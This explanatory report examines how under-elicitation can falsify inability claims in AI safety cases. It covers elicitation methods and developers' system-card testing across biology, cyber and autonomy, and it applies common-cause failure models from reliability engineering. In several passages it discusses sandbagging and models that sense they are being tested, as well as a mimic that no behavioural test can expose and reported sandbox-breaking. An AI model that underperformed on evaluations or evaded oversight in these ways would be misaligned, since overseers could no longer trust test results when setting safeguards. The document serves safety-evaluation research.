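# Under-elicitation as a Common Cause of Failure in Biological, Cyber and Autonomy Inability Claims

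## What does an inability argument claim, and where does elicitation enter it?

Before a company releases a large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, it usually tests whether the model could help cause great harm. Three dangers get much of the attention: help with making a biological weapon, serious cyberattacks, and autonomy, meaning completing long projects alone, including AI research or keeping itself running outside its developer's control. If the model fails at the test tasks, the company can make an inability argument, which is that the model is safe even without safeguards because it isn't capable of causing the harm.

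An inability argument depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's capabilities. Elicitation means getting a model to show in a test as much of its capability as a user, an attacker or the model itself could later bring out. Under-elicitation is testing that leaves some of that capability unseen. It can make a single inability claim false, and if testers use the same methods for biological, cyber and autonomy dangers, one shortfall could make all three claims false together. Engineers call this common-mode or common-cause failure.

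### The argument and its premises

Inability arguments usually form part of a safety case. The standard definition of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats, is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry began formally using safety cases in 1965.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied the method to AI and sorted the available arguments into four categories. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that the restrictions around the system would prevent it from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not cause one even if it could, and a deference argument relies on credible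 AI advisers' judgment that the system is safe. By analogy, a diamond is safe from a robber because he is an infant (inability), he is in jail (control), he does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm says the diamond is safe (deference). Inability arguments are the simplest to make for a weak system, and Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) observed in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that developers were relying primarily on them.

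Clymer and colleagues give the argument six premises:

1. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, has identified the strategies by which users or the AI system could cause the harm if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safe test tasks chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at those tasks.
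4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the capability that the system has for the proxy tasks.
5. The system will go on failing the proxy tasks while it learns, or while people modify it, during deployment.
6. The red team is competitive enough with users and with the system itself at finding harmful strategies.

Listing strategies and designing proxy tasks are mostly threat modelling, but every later step involves elicitation. The report that the model failed counts as evidence only because the testers fine-tuned it first, and the claim that fine-tuning reliably works is itself about elicitation. Clymer and colleagues doubt that anyone understands this well yet. Fine-tuning might miss an ability because the model can do the task by a route the training examples never show, because the examples are too few or too alike, because the training run goes badly, or because a very advanced system resists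 it.

The premise about deployment extends the elicitation claim into the future, because someone may write better software around the model next year. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews a safety case that adopted its inability branch from Google DeepMind. One of the open challenges, rated "high", is that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context may add a stealth capability that the tested model did not have. The case still holds because it now relies on control measures, and according to the review, there is good reason to drop the inability branch altogether.

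On the red team's competitiveness, Clymer and colleagues concede that no red team will find the best scaffold for every task. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop. They say developers can either show a safety margin, meaning that the model scores so far below the danger point that foreseeable improvements would not close the gap, or monitor progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. Withdrawal works only while nobody outside the developer has a copy.

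### What a failed test proves

If a model breaks into a test server, it can break into that server, and no doubt about the testers' methods will undo the result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a success a lower bound: the model can do at least this much. (How far the skill carries over to a real target is a separate question, as they point out.)

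A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the testers did not elicit it. The failed test alone cannot rule out the second explanation, so concluding that the model lacks the capability requires further evidence.

How much a failed test lowers the probability that a model has a capability depends on how well the testers elicited it. Let *e* be the probability that their methods would have produced a success if the model had the capability, and suppose that a model without it always fails. A failed test then multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1 − *e*. If the probability starts at 50%, a failure lowers it to about 9% when *e* = 0.9 and to 33% when *e* = 0.5, but leaves it unchanged when *e* = 0. These numbers are invented for illustration. Barnett and Thiergart find no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a capability as well as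 possible, so *e* is hard to estimate in practice.

For this reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats any capability claim that does not describe the elicitation used as a claim about one testing configuration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) treats the one-sidedness of tests as well known and tries to prove a stronger claim. In its model, a system that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can imitate a weaker system exactly, and no test of behaviour alone will expose it, however much effort goes into elicitation. An inability claim that rests only on behaviour must therefore assume that the model cooperates. The proof covers an idealised system with no memory between questions and leaves open whether any real model could compute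 such an imitation. It does imply that extra elicitation effort that raises *e* against ordinary shortfalls need not raise it against a perfect mimic.

### Four means of elicitation

Testers have four main ways to get more out of a model.

Prompting is choosing what to write to the model. For example, someone planning a holiday might ask a chatbot to list every cost before adding them up, rather than asking only for the total.

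Scaffolding is the software around the model. In a coding assistant, for example, the scaffold lets the model open the user's files, run the program, read the error message and try again. In a chat window without that software, the same model could only suggest code and wait for the user to reply.

Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts so that new drafts follow the firm's house style.

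More inference-time compute means letting the model do more computation on a task, usually measured in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. For example, a student can let a chatbot reason about a maths problem for ten minutes instead of ten seconds, or have it write twenty answers and keep the best.

These methods overlap, since a scaffold that makes a model retry also makes it use more tokens. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes other combinations, such as several copies of a model that criticise each other's work. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty would.

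### One cyber claim, followed down to its test

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a full inability argument for cyberattacks, with each claim in its own box and each assumption attached to the step that needs it. Following one claim from top to bottom shows where elicitation enters the argument.

The argument's top claim is that the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim is part of a larger case for the whole system, which also claims that separately acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total. Goemans and colleagues leave developers to support that second claim. They divide cyber risk into novel attacks, which they leave to monitoring after release, and conventional attacks, which they split into risk models. Each risk model names an attacker, a method and a target. In their worked example, the system must not raise a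 "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as the power or water supply. The non-expert might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, while the apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks because they reason that a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with hard ones.

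Evaluators cannot test this on a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. The template uses two suites of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must retrieve a hidden string from a target computer. One suite covers finding weaknesses and the other covers exploiting them. Evaluators set a threshold for each suite by estimating how non-experts and apprentices would score without the AI system. The template includes a side-claim that the tasks and thresholds are adequate, so that a score below the threshold means the risk model is of no concern.

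In the example, the model is then evaluated as an agent working through the exercises, and a human may give it hints. If the model scores below the threshold, the evaluators have only a score from one setup on one occasion. To get from that score to "the system cannot do this", Goemans and colleagues add another side-claim, that there was no under-elicitation. This means that the evaluation drew out the model's capabilities as fully as the risk model requires. The argument above it, up to the claim of no unacceptable cyber risk, depends on this side-claim.

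Under-elicitation can be divided into two kinds. Prosaic under-elicitation occurs when evaluators' efforts fall short of what the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably manage. Sandbagging occurs when the system deliberately underperforms for strategic reasons.

Prosaic under-elicitation is defined relative to the attacker, so testers need to do more for some attackers than for others. Modest effort may be enough for the data analyst. A well-resourced state, which in the template spends between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, which means repeated rounds of new prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds until spurious failures stop and further work brings little improvement. As evidence that the testers did enough, Goemans and colleagues suggest documentation with independent review, monitoring of public leaderboards for techniques that others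 have found, and fine-tuning results. They acknowledge that some actors keep their improvements secret, and that a state may own a private database of software vulnerabilities that would make better training material than anything the testers have. For both problems, they propose a threshold conservative enough to absorb the difference. This is again a safety margin, and choosing its size requires some idea of how large the unseen gain could be.

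Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and they relied mainly on fine-tuning for assurance against it.

The argument also assumes that prosaic under-elicitation and sandbagging together cover all the key sources of under-elicitation. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no evidence for this assumption, and there are grounds to doubt it. Joshua Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Redwood Research, 2025) lists two other ways a model might underperform. It might remain averse to harmful tasks even after training to comply with every request. Or it might imitate people, so that when asked to fool a detector, it writes what a human would write in reply, even though it could have worked out something better. Neither is sandbagging, because neither involves a strategy. Both might count as prosaic under-elicitation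 if better testers could have trained the habit away. However, prosaic under-elicitation is defined by comparing testers with a human attacker, so it would not cover a habit that no attacker could remove but that disappears on its own in some situation the model meets after release. In that case, the test would miss the capability even though the testers had matched the attacker and the model had not schemed.

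### Whose effort the test has to match

That leftover case matters little for the data analyst with $1,000 and a great deal for a model that acts alone. Clymer's post calls the two kinds of elicitation human-bounding and generalization-bounding. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could get from a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do because something in deployment triggers behaviour that the test did not. In both, the developer measures a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the untrusted party it replaces.

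In misuse cases the untrusted party is a person, so the developer can compare the red team's labour and skills with the attacker's. Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are probably more skilled than each of them. When researchers publish a better scaffold, the red team has access to it too. The comparison fails if the weights are public and the claim has to hold for years, because no red team can match the whole machine-learning research community. It is also weak when the attacker is a state. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think the assumption of adequate elicitation may be justifiable for misuse if testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning access and models without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. They do not claim that current tests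 meet this standard, and in their other paper they call it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook threats or under-elicit.

The European Union's code of practice for AI now says elicitation should match both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Company frameworks don't always meet this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50% on this point because the framework listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools without relating them to what attackers would try.

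An autonomy claim concerns what the model itself can do once it is in use, and there is no attacker whose budget anyone could estimate. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testers must get close to the "true limit" of the model's capabilities, but they currently see no clear way to justify assuming that testers have done so. Balesni and colleagues require nearly the same thing, though they would also accept a well-founded extrapolation from the measured score to the model's maximum capability. Redwood Research's post sketches how a developer might argue that testing has come close enough to that limit. The developer would list the ways a model could underperform, show that training for compliance removes those that would also appear during that training, and give separate reasons to think that narrowly targeted sandbagging is unlikely.

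Misuse and autonomy claims overlap somewhat. A model that withheld a skill from its testers and later offered it to an attacker would also undermine a misuse claim, although Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging "less relevant" in a safety case that deals only with misuse. Still, the same test can meet the standard for one kind of claim and not the other. A team with a decent scaffold and a week of prompt-writing may have done enough to support a claim about what a lone amateur hacker could do with the model, but far too little to support a claim about what the model could do by itself.

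## Which elicitation choices do the biological, cyber and autonomy claims share?

A company that tests a model for three dangers can save a lot of work by preparing the model once and running every set of tests on that version. System cards, the documents companies publish with new models, partly show how much of this preparation companies reuse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers biology in some detail. Anthropic released the model in September 2026 in two forms with identical weights. The public form, Claude Fable 5.1, blocks many biology and cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month and Mythos 5.2 in November.

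Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, at various points in training. They also make helpful-only models, which are trained to comply with requests, without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic tested both ordinary and helpful-only versions of Mythos 5.1.

The other two companies also combine tests across domains or add human judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) cites internal evaluations and expert assessments of GPT-6 Astra. Google put Gemini 3 Pro through one structured risk assessment that covered weapons information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation.

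| Developer and domain | Model version | Tests and settings | Testers | Shared, different or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology: work with people | Mythos 5.1, generally an earlier helpful-only snapshot | Extended thinking, web search, research tools; 16 hours for one exercise | Inside and outside experts, Anthropic fellows, Frontier Design Group | Shared: helpful-only model. Different: people judge the results |
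| Anthropic, biology: automated tests on known weapons | Mythos 5.1, several scores from the earlier helpful-only snapshot | Long virology tasks, virology questions with images, a DNA-screening test | Anthropic, with tests from SecureBio and others | Shared: helpful-only model. Not given with the results: number of trials, token limit |
| Anthropic, biology: automated tests on novel weapons | Mythos 5.1, final snapshot | RNA design, with 57 people as a comparison; predictions about viral shells | Anthropic, with Dyno Therapeutics | Shared: final snapshot. Different: tasks |
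| Anthropic, cyber | Mythos 5.1, final snapshot by default | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, ExploitGym | Anthropic | Shared: final snapshot. Different: tasks |
| Anthropic, autonomy | Mythos 5.1, final snapshot | Measures of research speed, comparison with Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic and METR | Shared: final snapshot. Different: evidence from daily work |
| OpenAI, cyber | GPT-6 Astra before release | Internal evaluations, expert assessments | OpenAI and experts | Different: expert judgement alongside tests |
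| Google, several domains | Gemini 3 Pro | Structured risk assessment | Google | Shared: one assessment process |

The tasks have little in common. Designing an RNA sequence, exploiting a flaw in Firefox and speeding up a research laboratory need different software and graders, so a fault in one task won't necessarily recur in another. The tools can differ too. Anthropic's biology testers had web search and research tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a cyber set-up in which the model could run Bash commands and its own Python programs. Its eight challenges covered reconnaissance, making tools, using them and operational security.

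Anthropic's tests do share the underlying model and, for the most part, the company that prepares it. Anthropic ran most of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house.

Anthropic gives conflicting accounts of which version it tested. Its summary of findings says all the catastrophic-risk evaluations used the final snapshot, but its biology section attributes several scores to the earlier helpful-only snapshot. The biology section is probably right, since it names the tests and explains the choice of snapshot. Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot representative, but if later training added biological skill, those tests measured a weaker model than the one Anthropic released.

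Anthropic reports average scores for the known-weapon tests but not the number of trials or the token limit, and refers readers to earlier cards for fuller descriptions. It also doesn't mention fine-tuning on those tasks, which Clymer and colleagues' version of the inability argument requires.

Small changes to a test can move the scores. Anthropic updated its image-based virology test so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings, which affect how much they reason before answering. Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and all four scores are far above the human experts' average of 0.221. But on one of the long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 against a benchmark of 0.80, so a drop as small as Opus 5's would have put it below the benchmark.

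Restrictions on the testing environment can affect several domains at once. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, after incidents involving its own models. The pause makes testing safer, but an attacker's model would still have internet access. If testers replaced those evaluations with offline ones, they could underestimate the model in every domain where looking things up helps.

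### One helpful-only model for many tests

An ordinary chatbot will probably refuse to help someone grow a dangerous virus. If a tester counts the refusal as a failure, the score reflects the refusal training and is weak evidence of what the model knows. Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores in red teaming, uplift trials and the automated tests on known weapons, so it used a helpful-only snapshot for those evaluations.

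A helpful-only model is convenient because compliance is useful in any domain. Once a developer has trained a model to answer harmful requests, it can give that model to both a virologist and a hacker. Anthropic tested helpful-only versions of Mythos 5.1 on biology and on influence operations, where the model has to plan and run a simulated covert campaign. It did the same with Opus 5 and, according to its *System Card* (2026), with Opus 5.5.

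Fine-tuning for a particular capability is harder to reuse. To make a model better at planning virology experiments, a developer needs good examples of such plans or a reliable way to grade the model's attempts. Neither would do much to teach the model to break into a server. Biology, cyber and AI research therefore each need their own data and training run, and the biology data might be dangerous. A developer with a few weeks before a release has a reason to make one helpful-only model and skip the three specialised ones.

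Anthropic's helpful-only model still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but similar refusals or underperformance could lower scores wherever testers use that model.

Anthropic bases its claim that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a leading weapons scientist on weaknesses including poor calibration, weak new ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Red teamers reported wrong orders of magnitude and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. They also found that the model kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these problems "may be more pronounced in the helpful-only model variant" that the red teamers used. Removing the refusals may therefore have made the model look less capable in other ways.

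This doesn't overturn the claim, because Anthropic saw some of the same problems outside the helpful-only versions and ran the automated tests on novel weapons on the final snapshot. But a tester measuring how well the model reasons about weapons has to choose between a version that may refuse and one that may reason worse, so neither score is a reliable upper limit on the model's ability.

Many tests can also share the same check for hidden underperformance. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations of that earlier model. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Checking many tests for the same problem this way takes little effort, but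 if the grader cannot recognise a kind of underperformance, it will miss it in all of them.

The model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Up to 43% of the automated behaviour checks showed possible signs of it, according to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*. Those checks examine behaviour rather than capability, and a model can suspect a test without deliberately failing it. Anthropic's monitoring of the previous version, Mythos 5.1, found no sandbagging. Still, the biological, cyber and autonomy tests all use the same model, so deliberate underperformance during tests could affect all three results.

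### Evidence from people and everyday use

Some evidence comes from people working with the model rather than from automated scores. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. In expert red teaming, specialists work with the model on a dangerous scenario and judge how much it helped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists both, along with a survey of how staff used the model and red teaming by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre.

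People can get around some of the limits of an automated test. A biologist who spots a wrong dose can point it out and ask again, whereas fixed prompts stay the same when the model makes a mistake. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 readily revised its overoptimistic plans when users challenged them, and that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors.

These methods still depend on some of the same preparation. Participants in the human-run biology tests of Mythos 5.1 generally used the earlier helpful-only snapshot. If that snapshot had lost some ability, or had not yet gained it, a panel of experts would be limited in the same way as an automated test, even though the panel's judgement is independent of the automated grader.

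Experts also differ in what they get from a model or in how they judge it. Two of the chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert put it at the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's science fellows, who were red teaming for the first time, said they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that elicited useful information. A panel with different skills might have rated the same model differently.

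Time and software also limited the biology exercises with human participants. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, five PhD-level biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The task was a harmless stand-in for weapons work and tested whether such teams could match world-leading specialists. Anthropic again used 16-hour tasks for Mythos 5.2. According to the model's card, as quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the teams ran into significant operational problems that came from the product and its tools and not necessarily from the model. Replacing an automated test with human participants therefore did not remove the scaffolding problem.

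Evidence about autonomy comes more from people using the model in their ordinary work. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reports that by the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic was relying on a staff survey because its tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the AI research threshold. Staff who use a model every day may discover abilities that a short test would miss, but they can only report on the uses they have tried.

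For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed how fast its AI research was progressing and whether the model could replace its researchers and engineers. It found no sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI, and judged that the model was not close to replacing staff, especially senior ones. The pace measure doesn't rely on proxy tasks or token limits, since it tracks the result of everyone's work. But it depends on how well staff have learned to use the model, and it can show an acceleration only after it has happened.

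Real use provides cyber evidence too. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to look for flaws in Firefox. Help Net Security reports that a Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Such finds set a lower bound on a model's capability, as successful tests do, but a defender who finds nothing may have used the model badly.

Outside testers add some independence, but how much depends on what they receive. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. METR, a non-profit that studies how much AI systems can do on their own, worked with an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. This makes an inability claim about the released model more cautious, whereas testing an older and weaker snapshot for biology could understate the released model's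 abilities. METR's published points also include results Anthropic reported from its own internal tests, so only part of METR's assessment is independent of Anthropic's elicitation.

### Which inability claims do developers still rely on?

OpenAI has given up two important inability claims. Since July 2025, it has treated its leading models as High in biology. High is the level below Critical in its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI can therefore no longer argue that these models are safe because they cannot cause the harms at that level, and any remaining inability claim in biology concerns Critical.

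In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Under this standard, a developer gives up an inability claim as soon as it becomes doubtful, even if the model has not succeeded at the dangerous task. This makes the developer less exposed to under-elicitation than one that waits for proof of capability. By September, OpenAI (2026) was calling Astra its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

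The safety argument for Astra's cyber skills therefore has to rest on something else, mainly safeguards and restricted access. OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first, then expand defensive use through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI has since introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which can find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

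Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. In an April 2026 update to its earlier announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold, an early warning that the model was getting closer to the Critical Capability Level, but Google still claimed that it fell short of that level. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now includes a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, whose card was updated in October 2026.

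Anthropic still makes inability claims in all three domains, though it has narrowed them. In biology and chemistry, it treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon. It says this is a conservative choice, because it is not fully confident that the models have reached that threshold. It still claims that they have not reached CB-2, the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons.

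That claim has become harder to make. Anthropic called its judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that Mythos 5.1 and then Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2, citing several of the same weaknesses in both. In November it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. The threshold has also changed, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the definitions for novel weapons and automated AI research. Any comparison of verdicts from before and after the update would need to allow for this.

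In cyber, Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. It also places Mythos 5.2 below its Tier 2, which involves running cyber operations entirely alone, inventing new means of attack and adapting to keep access. Thezvi agrees with the verdict on CB-2 but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind in both biology and cyber. Mythos 5.2 has nearly reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer support an inability claim. ExploitGym has 869 tasks, some of them impossible, and Mythos 5.2 solved 341. The remaining failures could support an inability claim, but only if someone can say how many of those tasks a better-equipped model would solve.

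The largest recent change is in autonomy. Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the Mythos 5.2 card, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic placed the model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day, in an amended prospectus, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects the acceleration.

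Thezvi argues that Mythos 5.2 should already have counted. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, although that estimate concerned a later internal model. Thezvi also cites an estimate of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. That interval includes 2, so the estimate is consistent with a doubling but doesn't establish one.

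Doubling the pace of research is also different from an AI doing research alone, because people with much better tools could produce the same acceleration. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but was uncertain. The claim that the model cannot fully automate research therefore still stands, although Anthropic no longer claims that its AI research remains below the acceleration threshold. Anthropic warned in the same prospectus that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

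## How does one shared error change the chance that several claims fail?

Anthropic's tests in all three domains rely on much of the same model preparation, so one flaw in that preparation could make several results too low at once. Reliability engineers have dealt with similar problems for decades, because a backup is useful only if it keeps working when the main equipment breaks.

### Common-cause failure

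Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, and each has a 5% chance of failing in a power cut. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.25% of power cuts. But if both are in the basement, one flood can stop them together.

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a common-cause failure as one in which two or more components fail concurrently through a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. In the hospital, the flood is the cause, and the basement is the coupling mechanism because it exposes both generators to the same water. For inability claims, the cause might be a helpful-only snapshot that has lost some ability, or a scaffold that stops too early. The coupling mechanism is the decision to use that snapshot or scaffold in many tests.

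Some engineers distinguish common-cause from common-mode failure. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "common mode" for systems that fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. They use "common cause" when one underlying problem, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, produces highly correlated failures. A failure can be both, as it would be if three inability claims all understated a model's capabilities because of one weak scaffold.

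McDermid and his co-authors argue that a search for shared causes must cover the development process as well as the finished system. They worry mainly about training data, since two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. The same reasoning applies to how a developer prepares a model for testing.

The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. If each component fails with probability *Q*, the model attributes a fraction *β* of those failures to a common cause and the rest to the component's own faults. According to *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the software company PTC, the model assumes that the common cause makes every component in the group fail, and it ignores the chance of several independent failures. The probability that the whole group fails is therefore *βQ*.

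With three components, a 5% failure probability for each and a *β* of 10%, the chance that all three fail is 0.5%. If the components failed independently, it would be 0.0125%, so a common cause behind a tenth of each component's failures makes losing all three 40 times as likely.

Most models of common-cause failure rely on operational data, as Shorthill and colleagues note. Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, engineers can instead answer a checklist about design, implementation and operation and convert the score into an estimate of *β*. AI developers have no comparable operational data, so any *β* for inability claims would be mostly a judgement.

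The model is also too simple for these claims. Unlike a flood, which stops every generator in the basement, a weak scaffold might make one inability claim false and leave another true.

### One uncertain number in several estimates

Estimates of failure rates can be wrong together even if no single event breaks all the components. Two pumps of the same design might break down for unrelated reasons, but an engineer will probably use the same records to estimate both failure rates. If those records make the pumps look too reliable, both estimates will be too low. Nuclear engineers call this state-of-knowledge correlation, which George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan drew attention to in 1981.

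For example, suppose both pumps have the same failure probability, and the engineer thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is 5%, and squaring 5% gives a 0.25% chance that both fail. But the correct calculation squares each possibility before averaging. At 1%, both pumps fail 0.01% of the time, and at 9% they both fail 0.81% of the time, so the average is 0.41%. In general, if *p* is the uncertain failure probability:

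E[*p*²] = (E[*p*])² + Var(*p*)

The error from squaring the average grows with the variance, Var(*p*), which measures how uncertain the engineer is about *p*. The error also grows with the number of pumps. For three pumps, the correct answer is 0.0365%, nearly three times the 0.0125% that comes from cubing 5%.

*Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, gives guidance on when a shared error matters. In each trial of a simulation, engineers should draw one failure rate and use it for all similar pumps, which correlates their rates, instead of drawing a separate rate for each. If the 95th percentile of the failure rate is three times the median (a range factor of 3), the correlation changes the total risk by less than 10% as long as accidents that need two linked failures make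 up less than about 18% of that total. For accidents that need three linked failures, the limit is about 3%.

In several reactor models that EPRI surveyed, the correlation raised the calculated frequency of core damage by less than 10%. The effect tends to be small when there are many accident sequences and the important ones don't require similar parts to fail together. It can be large for sequences that do require this, such as those in which several valves rupture at the same time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells plant operators to include the correlation in their calculations or justify leaving it out as negligible.

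Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that the standard treatment is overly conservative, and that assuming uncorrelated data is more realistic and still errs on the side of caution. Which assumption fits better depends largely on whether the pumps share a failure rate. If they all have the same unknown rate, a mistake about one pump's rate applies to all of them, but if their rates differ, a bad rate for one is weaker evidence about the others.

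Inability claims depend on a similar uncertain number, *e*, the chance that testing reveals a capability the model has. Suppose the biology, cyber and autonomy teams all estimate *e* at 0.9 because the same elicitation methods worked well on last year's model. If the true value is 0.5, all three teams are overconfident. But elicitation may work better in one domain than in another, in which case a mistake about cyber might not recur in biology.

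### Three claims and one shared error

The following example uses illustrative numbers. A developer makes three inability claims, and each has a 5% chance of being false. There is a 10% chance that the developer's elicitation has a serious error that affects all three domains. If it does, each claim fails with probability 40%. If it doesn't, each claim fails with probability 1.11%. This keeps the overall chance for each claim at 5%:

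0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.0111 = 0.05

Apart from the shared error, the claims fail independently. The probability that all three fail is then:

0.10 × 0.40³ + 0.90 × 0.0111³ = 0.0064

That is 0.64%, about 50 times the 0.0125% that the developer would get by multiplying 5% by itself three times.

The shared error also lowers the chance that at least one claim fails, from 14.3% if the claims are independent to 10.8%. Picnics show the same effect. If someone plans three picnics in different months, each with a 5% chance of rain, there is a 14.3% chance that rain spoils at least one. If she holds all three on the same day, that chance falls to 5%, but rain would spoil them all. The expected number of spoiled picnics is 0.15 either way. Likewise, the developer should expect 0.15 failed claims with or without the shared error, because the error only changes how the failures cluster.

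The 10% and 40% could easily be different, so the table's three columns with a shared error vary how common the error is and how often it overturns a claim. Each claim has a 5% chance of failing in every column, and where there is a shared error, it accounts for four of those five percentage points.

| | No shared error | Error has 20% chance, overturns each claim 20% of the time | Error has 10% chance, overturns each claim 40% of the time | Error has 5% chance, overturns each claim 80% of the time |
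|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a claim fails without the error | 5% | 1.25% | 1.11% | 1.05% |
| At least one claim fails | 14.3% | 12.7% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| All three fail | 0.0125% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 2.6% |
| A second claim fails, given that one has failed | 5% | 16% | 32% | 64% |

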